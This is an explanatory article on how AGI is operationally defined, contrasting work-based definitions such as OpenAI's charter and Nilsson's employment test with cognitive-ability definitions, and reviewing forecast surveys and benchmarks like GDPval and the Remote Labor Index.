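# Defining AGI by human work or by cognitive ability: the competing operational definitions

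## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with human-level or better ability across a wide range of tasks. Researchers and companies roughly agree on this, but disagree about what would count as having built one. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an AI system to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

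The two definitions can give opposite answers about the same machine. A system might do the work of accountants, translators and programmers better than they do, but forget every conversation once it ends. Under the charter's wording, it may be well on its way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI, because their definition requires the ability to store new memories. Another system might have the reasoning, memory and perception of a bright graduate but no knowledge of any trade. It could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and still do very little that an employer would pay for until somebody trained it.

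### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that equal or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, that can draw on general knowledge in their reasoning, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. Such systems did not need to be conscious or to resemble a brain. Gubrud cared that they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, because he thought that people, who get tired and resist orders, had limited military production during the Cold War. His definition combines a comparison with the brain and a claim about replacing people at work, two ideas that later definitions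 separated.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, had not seen Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". He explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he worried the title would cause offence, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had reservations, but he liked the echo of the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

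Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) gave that name to research that explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, attributes the term's popularity to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its older, broader goal. The term therefore entered wide use as the label of a research programme, without a test for whether a system qualified. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

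### Replacing the question with a test

Turing (1950) faced a similar difficulty in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, when he took up the question of whether machines can think. He declined to begin by defining "machine" and "think", because if common usage fixed their meanings, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about an imitation game. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played.

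Two people with different theories of thinking can watch the game, count the interrogator's mistakes and agree on the result, even if they doubt that the game has much to do with thought. They could not have reached agreement that way on the original question. An operational definition is meant to produce this kind of agreement by specifying which observations would settle whether the thing it defines is present.

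An operational definition can be taken strictly or loosely, and the physicist P. W. Bridgman took it strictly in 1927. In the passage that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he holds that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", so a different measuring procedure gives a different concept. On this view, OpenAI and Hendrycks and colleagues would be using "AGI" for two different things and would have nothing to disagree about, which is an unsatisfying way to end the dispute. Aguilera Briones (2026) comes close to this view in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which compares three prominent proposals and concludes that they measure three different quantities rather than estimating the same one.

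On the loose reading, a test is evidence of something beyond the test. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, state their definition in a sentence, propose a large set of tasks to make it measurable, and allow that other tasks and weightings could be reasonable too. Arguing about whether somebody has picked the right tasks makes sense only on this reading.

### The five choices

The description "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open, as Aguilera Briones points out, which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Anyone applying it would also need to know exactly what to count and how much of it is enough. Every definition of AGI involves these five choices, and the person who applies the definition has to make any that it leaves unspecified.

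Definitions of AGI can be grouped by what they count. Work-based definitions, such as OpenAI's, treat a system as AGI when it can do the tasks or jobs that employers pay people to do, by whatever means. Cognitive definitions are of two kinds. An ability-profile definition, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, scores a system on a list of separate mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and perception, whatever their market value. Fortune (2026) described theirs as one of a string of recent attempts to measure intelligence more rigorously. A learning-efficiency definition scores how quickly a system acquires new skills, an approach that Aguilera Briones associates with the researcher François Chollet. If two people speak equally good Finnish, but one needed a year to learn it and the other needed ten, they have the same ability profile for Finnish even though the first learned it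 more efficiently.

Some proposals fall into more than one of these categories. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a series of levels for grading systems by how well they perform non-physical tasks. Scientific American reported that these tasks included learning new skills.

Definitions of AGI have come to cover fewer tasks over the years, mostly by dropping physical work. In 1970, computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, robots kept struggling to handle objects, and common definitions of AGI then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial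 general intelligence remains murky* describes a more recent narrowing, to only the economically valuable part of what people do at a computer.

OpenAI's charter is hard to place on this scale because its definition neither mentions physical work nor excludes it, and physical jobs such as nursing, building and driving are economically valuable. Readers who include physical work will probably expect AGI to need capable robots, while others may be content with software. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids the ambiguity by restricting its definition to non-physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". But they exclude specialised economic know-how as well, which must make up much of what OpenAI had in mind.

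A definition also has to specify the reference group, the humans it compares the system with. The charter says only "humans". Hardly any adults could read a chest X-ray or draw up a contract, so a barely competent machine can outperform the median adult at most professions, but it has to be good to outperform the people who practise them. METR specifies an expert level. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult, by which they mean the abilities such individuals often have, not the pooled knowledge of all of them. Their scoring is stricter than that description suggests, because they say full marks correspond to a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than one would expect of a typical college graduate.

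A definition also needs a threshold. If the definition covers many tasks, the threshold needs an aggregation rule, which combines the separate results into one score or verdict. The choice of rule matters because machines tend to have a jagged profile, with ability far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. For example, if human performance is set at 100 on each of ten tasks, an imaginary machine might score 150 on seven of them and 40 on the other three.

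| Aggregation rule | Result for the imaginary machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The average must reach 100 | 117 | Pass |
| The machine must win on most tasks | 7 of 10 | Pass |
| The machine must win on every task | 7 of 10 | Fail |
| The average must reach 100, with each score capped at 100 | 82 | Fail |

OpenAI's "most" means a majority, and "outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. However, the charter doesn't say whether the majority is of tasks, occupations, hours or wages. The choice matters because a machine that took over a handful of very well-paid occupations would account for a much larger share of wages than of hours. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system only to match the human standard, but it must do so in all ten of their abilities. Each ability contributes at most 10% to the total, and only 100% signifies AGI, so extra skill in mathematics cannot make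 up for missing memory. A total below 100% is less informative. They warn that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, and they recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total. The DeepMind ladder has graded thresholds, but Scientific American noted that the researchers had not specified which tasks to use, or how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow.

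A definition has to specify the conditions of the comparison with humans, which are autonomy, tools, cost and time. OpenAI's charter mentions only autonomy. A machine that outperformed lawyers at ten times their fee would fit the charter's wording for legal work, though few clients would hire it. Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter notion, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Aguilera Briones summarises as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This adds cost and replaces the charter's "most" with "every". METR's definition adds duration by including complex projects that take months. Hendrycks and colleagues include time in what they measure, since speed at simple mental tasks is one of their ten abilities, but they do not consider price.

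Tools are harder to specify, because a model rarely works alone. Its harness is the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test or a job, and the same model can do better or worse depending on the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as workarounds that can hide a weak memory, so a grader who follows them has to separate what the model can do from what the harness does for it. Somebody applying the charter has less reason to separate the two, because the charter is concerned with whether the work gets done, although "highly autonomous" presumably rules out a harness in which a person does some of the work.

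### From the definition to a test

Nobody can test a system on most of the world's work, or on every use people make of memory, so researchers test it on a sample. The sample is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. The relevance of a benchmark result to AGI depends on the benchmark's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it claims to measure. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that with AI this is "really hard to know".

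Exams for people have a milder form of the same problem. A bar exam covers a small part of what lawyers do, and the examiners infer that a candidate who can answer its questions can probably also follow a client's story and notice that a document is missing. This inference works fairly well because people who do well on one set of mental tasks tend to do well on others. A machine with a jagged profile may pass the exam but lack those other skills. Its training data may also have included similar questions. Mitchell warns that a machine's score does not necessarily mean it can do what a person with a similar score could do.

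Hendrycks and colleagues try to protect their definition from this by tying it to descriptions of tasks rather than to any particular dataset. They usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones. This approach requires human graders, and they accept that different graders may give different scores. A fixed benchmark gives more repeatable results, but somebody still has to argue that it represents everything it is meant to measure. The same is true for work-based definitions, since a benchmark of accounting tasks is only a sample of accountancy, and its construct validity depends on how closely the work it omits resembles the work it includes.

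## Definitions based on human work

People judged machines by the jobs they might take over long before anybody spoke of AGI. In a 1957 talk quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed and that these abilities would improve rapidly. That forecast was not about work, but in *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online collection of AI predictions, quotes that sentence and lists it as wrong because no general-purpose machine could do arbitrary human work in 1985.

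The 1957 claim is much harder to judge than the 1965 forecast because people still disagree about whether machines think. The forecast had a deadline, and "any work" left no threshold to dispute. It was also about what machines would be capable of, so banning them from factories would not have made it false. Its one ambiguity is "a man", which could mean one person with one trade or men in general with all their trades.

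### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, turned the idea into a procedure in a 2005 article for AI Magazine, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The tester takes a list of occupations, such as the classifications on the job site America's Job Bank, and the score is the fraction that machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the article's central passage.

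Nilsson's sample of jobs included paralegals, computer programmers and financial examiners, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them.

Unlike the imitation game, this test gives a percentage, so it can show progress years before any system passes. The bar for each job is fairly low, because employers keep many workers whose performance is only acceptable.

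Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, but later decided it was enough to test whether people had the capability to automate them. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) explains that this was partly because many current jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. The change also keeps employers' hiring choices from affecting the result. For example, a hospital might keep human receptionists because patients like them, even if software could do the job.

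The tester still has to measure a capability that nobody is using. MIRI suggests a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. These exams have the same weakness as the bar exam, because their designers assumed a human candidate. MIRI worries instead that no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, so the test demands more of a machine than of any person. It replies that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train much faster.

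This reply is reasonable, but it changes the question from which jobs a machine can do now to which jobs it could learn. Nilsson cared about learning as well. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him rejecting the use of special-purpose systems to automate the economy. He argued instead for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Such a system would start with a minimal, though extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

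A system can pass the employment test without meeting this preference. Suppose a company wrote a separate program for each of the thousand jobs on a list and sold them as one product. The product would score 100%, even though none of its programs could learn a job that was not on the list. MIRI describes a similar bundle of narrow programs, which it calls "Kludge AI", and says it would not be generally intelligent because it could not necessarily transfer what it learned in one domain to another.

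Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal because they thought human intelligence too varied for a detailed measuring system. They added the condition that no one should have to reprogram the system for a new task, which would exclude the box of programs. Their example of a failure is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*. Moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have required engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score new data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for each new sort of task.

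### The charter, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't list jobs or require that the system be educable. The definition has practical consequences because OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and estimating that chance requires deciding what would count as success.

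OpenAI did not specify how much human help a **"highly autonomous"** system may receive. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever, two of the company's founders, replaced the phrase with "automated systems", a weaker term that would include a car wash. They also described a computer system that does its work with minimal human input. Human workers are not fully autonomous either: a junior lawyer's drafts go to a partner, and a bookkeeper asks the client about missing receipts. A fair reading would allow a machine as much supervision as a competent person in the same job gets. Under that reading, a system that needs someone to intervene every twenty minutes fails even if its finished work is excellent.

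The plural "systems" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each system must outperform humans across most work, or that specialised systems could do so together. The word "general" in AGI favours the first reading, but a collection of a thousand specialised programs would arguably satisfy the second.

**"Outperform"** is a higher bar than Nilsson's "acceptably" or Google's "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", as quoted by Fletcher and Khan (2026) in *Pathways to AGI*. But outperforming someone can mean working better, faster or for less money, and a machine may manage only one of these. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, combines them by defining human-level performance on a task as the level at which people would no longer be employed to do it. Price and speed then count to the extent that employers care about them. The essay concedes that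 some employers will replace good workers with worse but cheaper machines, but predicts that this will happen in relatively few jobs.

Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" could mean the best human at each task, a random one, an average of everybody, or even humanity working together. *Beyond the Turing Test* recommends comparing machines with the people who currently do the task for a living. This seems the right choice for a definition about work, because a builder deciding between a machine and an electrician needs to know how the machine compares with electricians, not with the average adult.

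The obvious way to measure **"economically valuable work"** is by what someone pays for it, which counts a nursery's care of a toddler but not a parent's unpaid care. By that measure, a country could move closer to AGI, or further from it, by sending more children to nurseries, even if the machines stayed the same.

OpenAI has not kept to the wording. Its later page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a cognitive definition that does not mention work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company's mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but does not define AGI.

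### Most of what?

The remaining word, "most", is the hardest to interpret. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do office work for a wage of 40 each and 40 do manual work for 70 each. A new system outperforms all the office workers and none of the manual workers.

| What "most" is a share of | Covered by the system | Share | Is it "most"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60 of 100 | 60% | Yes |
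| Pay | 2,400 of 5,200 | 46% | No |

Everyone in this economy could agree on what the system can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Counting tasks would give another answer. A different system that could do only 90% of the tasks in each job could not do any job completely.

Some definitions do specify the denominator. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a particular job if an employer who has seen it do the job, without knowing it is an AI, decides to hire it. Mann sets the threshold at 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, although he calls the result "transformative AI" rather than AGI. The office system in the example would fall short under this weighting, at 46%.

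A specified denominator can still change, because automation changes prices. Suppose competition between suppliers cuts the price of automated office work from 40 to 4 per job's worth. The machines still do all of it, but customers now pay 240 for office work and 2,800 for manual work, so the machines' share of the total has fallen from 46% to 8%. That share will fall further once the 60 former office workers find new paid work.

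Something like this happened to farming. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines such as tractors and combine harvesters now do most of that work. These machines still don't count as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because farming has become a small part of the economy and people have moved to other jobs.

One response is to fix the list of jobs at a particular date. A definition could require, for example, that AI be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. People alive today know what those jobs are, so they can picture how large a change the definition describes. But fifty years of ordinary software development might meet the definition gradually, one occupation at a time, without producing anything people would want to call AGI. If the list had dated from when most people farmed, farm machinery would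 have done much of the automation the definition required.

The alternative is to let the list of jobs change over time, and to require that AI can do most of the work that people still find worth paying for after the economy has adjusted. Farm machinery correctly fails this test, but the test can also miss a very large change. If software did all the world's desk work for almost nothing while manual labor stayed scarce, nearly all income might go to manual workers, and AI's share of paid work would look tiny. A fixed list is probably better for forecasting, because it is hard to settle a bet about jobs that do not exist yet, but forecasters still need to agree on whether to count jobs or pay.

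### Earning money, and learning a job in a few days

Some proposals give the machine a single demanding assignment instead of a list. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test he called a "modern Turing test", in which an AI is given $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million (Fortune, 2023). According to a report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the AI would research an online business opportunity, generate blueprints for a product and find a manufacturer. Suleyman restated the test in January 2026 and specified that the AI must make the money legally, according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

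A bank balance is easy to check, and the assignment would exercise planning, judgement and persistence. But an agent could pass by luck, which is a serious problem. If investors gave $100,000 each to a thousand mediocre agents, a few might well reach $1 million and appear capable. Failure would not prove much either, because most competent people could not multiply their money by ten. The test also covers only one occupation, running a business. Suleyman presents it as a measure of "artificial capable intelligence", a milestone on the way to AGI, rather than of AGI itself.

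Others have been less careful with similar criteria. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived. According to Fortune, he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose definition involved an AI building a company worth $1 billion, and he added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Few researchers accept this definition. METR lists two more criteria based on money rather than abilities: world economic growth of 10%, and $100 billion in profits, a threshold from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. Whether an AI system meets any of these criteria depends partly on customers, competitors and regulators, so the same software could qualify in one decade and not in another.

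Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, stays closer to Nilsson. His *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the subject is either a machine or a skilled professional. The subject gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking actual calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

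Ng wants the judge to keep the assignment secret until the test because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to published benchmarks. He also wants to avoid rewarding imitation. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran a version of the Turing test, programs needed to fake human typing errors to fool the judges. In Ng's test, seeming human helps a machine only if the job requires it.

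The training period is the best feature of the proposal because it tests whether the machine can learn a job, which Nilsson wanted but his scoring rule left out. Ng does not specify how many jobs a machine must learn before it passes. One success at call-centre work would show very little about bookkeeping. If a single failure disqualified a machine, a judge could always find an assignment it would fail, as a judge could with any human professional. A competition would need many judges and a rule for combining their results, and would then start to resemble Nilsson's fraction, restricted to remote work.

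Ng says it would be good if every system failed, because this would reduce the hype around AGI. He believes that companies use a much lower bar when they announce that AGI is a few quarters away, and that students have avoided whole fields of study as a result.

### What the wording does to forecasts

The best evidence that these details matter is a survey in which two terms with similar meanings produced dates 69 years apart. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked about HLMI, which concerns every task, and others about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers gave even odds of HLMI by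 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or close to it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that FAOL comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But this explanation doesn't fit the survey, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption.

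Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they did not know what caused the gap, but they offered several possible explanations. Only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL questions came after others about when machines would take over particular occupations, and thinking through concrete cases may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured more physical work when they read "occupations", or thought about adoption despite the instructions. *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents were probably not thinking very carefully, or else expected customers to insist on humans in some jobs.

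The gap is much smaller for early dates, at only ten years. The researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. So the wording mostly affects when people expect the last and hardest work to be automated. This fits the idea that naming occupations brings difficult cases to mind, but does not prove it.

Both dates have also changed a lot. In the survey a year earlier, the even-odds dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. In an update published in September 2026, the HLMI date moved earlier again, to 2042. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change in the HLMI date that made news between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

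The definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has two AGI questions, and each requires a single system to pass a set of tests. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a Turing test, answer puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a longer and tougher Turing test, score highly on exams in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car.

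| Target | What the machine must beat or pass | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Four tests, none of them a job | August 2028 (as of July 2026) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Four harder tests, one with a robot | October 2032 (as of July 2026) |
| HLMI | Human workers at every task | 2047 (2023 survey), 2042 (2026 update) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
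| FAOL | Human workers in every occupation | 2116 (2023 survey) |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look earlier than they are because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its experts gave that an 80% chance. Someone who accepts both the dates and the 80% figure would give only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and would put even odds somewhat later.

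Wording alone does not explain the differences in the table. Different people answered in different years, and Metaculus users may be more optimistic about AI than academics. The comparison of HLMI with FAOL is the most informative because both dates come from one survey of one population. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain a good part of the disagreement about AGI dates but not all of it. People in the same organisation, using the same definition and the same data, still make very different forecasts.

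### Why count jobs at all

Despite these difficulties, the main reason to define AGI by work is that much of its effect on society would come from work. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that when a machine takes over a job, costs fall, the person it replaces has to look for other work, and companies gain a huge incentive to build more capable machines. These things happen whether or not the machine "really" thinks.

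The definition also avoids having to guess which mental ability matters most, a guess researchers have got wrong before. MIRI cites a 1958 claim by Allen Newell and his colleagues that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would be very close to superhuman intelligence. Machines later surpassed the best human players but could do little else. MIRI's other example is Google's driverless car, whose engineers relied on what MIRI calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in advance. These shortcuts count against using driving as a sign of general intelligence, but they hardly matter under a definition based on work, where the test is whether human taxi drivers are still needed.

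Employers already make this kind of judgement, and they lose money when they get it wrong. A firm that replaces its accountants because of an impressive demonstration will find out at the end of the tax year whether the system can do their work. According to *Beyond the Turing Test*, the great advantage of the labour market over staged tests is that anyone can see whether people still do a job.

The essay also describes the limits of using employment as evidence. For many tasks, nobody collects employment figures. People may keep a job that a machine could do because the law requires a licensed professional, because the task is part of a larger job that no machine can fully do, or because employers are slow to trust something new. The evidence also appears well after the machine has become good enough, so it can't be used to evaluate a model released last week.

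Employers solve the same problem with interviews when they hire people. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that interviews are hopeless for AI, partly because, as with exams, one strong performance by a program is poor evidence of wider competence. Interview questions also need little background knowledge, which suits language models, while a real job depends on context accumulated over months about customers, colleagues and past decisions.

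The essay therefore recommends a test closer to a trial period, in which experts grade a substantial project that would take a skilled person hours, days or ideally longer. For a programming project, they would check how well the code meets the requirements, how efficient it is and how easily somebody else could maintain it. Such testing is slow and expensive, and the essay offers no good way to do it for jobs that consist largely of dealing with co-workers or customers. Those include many of the occupations on Nilsson's list, from receptionist to marriage counsellor.

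## Tests that compare AI with paid workers

Several organisations have now built tests that resemble the trial projects *Beyond the Turing Test* recommended. OpenAI made GDPval, while the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, made the Remote Labor Index. METR measures what it calls a "time horizon". Each provides a measurement that a work-based definition of AGI can use, though none is itself a definition.

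The results of these tests can differ widely. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the best model did at least as well as professionals in 74% of GDPval's comparisons. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests jobs from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

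GDPval's occupations range from software engineers to nurses and journalists, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* reported. Because the test excludes physical work, a model can equal nurses on it by doing their paperwork well. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model can do a nurse's whole job.

Professionals with an average of 14 years in the job wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's finished product. Other people reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks. The main scores come from a public subset of 220, each of which would take an expert about seven hours.

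Brand and Burnham describe one task in which an account manager at a medical-equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must find certain World Health Organization standards on the web and produce an Excel file. Someone from the same occupation then looks at the request, the price list and two unlabelled quotes, one by the model and one by the human expert, and decides which is better or calls it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the launch results, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave nine verdicts per model on each task.

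A model's score is the percentage of verdicts in which it wins or ties. When GDPval launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Brand and Burnham judged GDPval the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, gives results on several other tests of professional work but none on GDPval.

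The 74% score measures how the model's work compares with that of experts, not the share of the work that the model can do. Two equally good experts who never tied would each score 50% against the other, so a model that scores 50% can be as good as a professional. The score isn't a share of pay either. An occupation's total pay helps decide whether GDPval includes it, but every included occupation contributes the same number of tasks. GDPval therefore doesn't settle what "most" in the charter is a share of.

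The verdicts are also noisy. Two experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time, on a scale where a tie counts as half a win. Random verdicts would agree about 50% of the time. The grading was not perfectly blind either, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Work that loses to an expert's can still be useful, but the win rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous medical recommendation equally as losses. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of cases, the new experts preferred the model's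 version.

The paper also has a calculation of what the scores might mean for an employer. A professional asks the model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task from scratch if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time needed to check its work, *w* is its win rate, and *H* is the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 minutes, *w* was 39% and *H* was 404 minutes, which gives a total of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft 90 times faster than the expert, but an expert who used it would finish only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have finished sooner working alone.

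The formula is probably too pessimistic in one way, because nobody needs to redo a draft that is only slightly worse than an expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it also leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work. On the other hand, it doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes that the checker misses.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected work that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients. One of the senior researchers was Dan Hendrycks, who also led *A Definition of AGI*. The team advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After filtering the samples heavily and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product, and most include the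 hours and price. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what happened when AI agents took the job. They received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a 3D model as well as realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. An evaluator reads the brief, studies the professional's ring, opens the agent's files and chooses one of three ratings:

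1. The work is not as good as the professional's, and a "reasonable client" would not accept it.
2. The work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and the client would accept it.
3. The work meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's.

Three evaluators decide each result by majority. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that earn a 2 or a 3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs it modelled to hold the stone were crude and rounded, and a client would not have accepted the work. The ring therefore got no more credit than a corrupted file would have.

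At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered a large improvement, and Scale Labs, which runs the manual evaluations, has since published higher scores.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
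| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

GPT-6 Astra is just behind Opus 5.5 with 20.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 17.9%. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one project out of 240, 51 to 50. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but simple sampling error on this many projects is around five percentage points either way, so the gap is too small to show which of the two models is better at freelance work.

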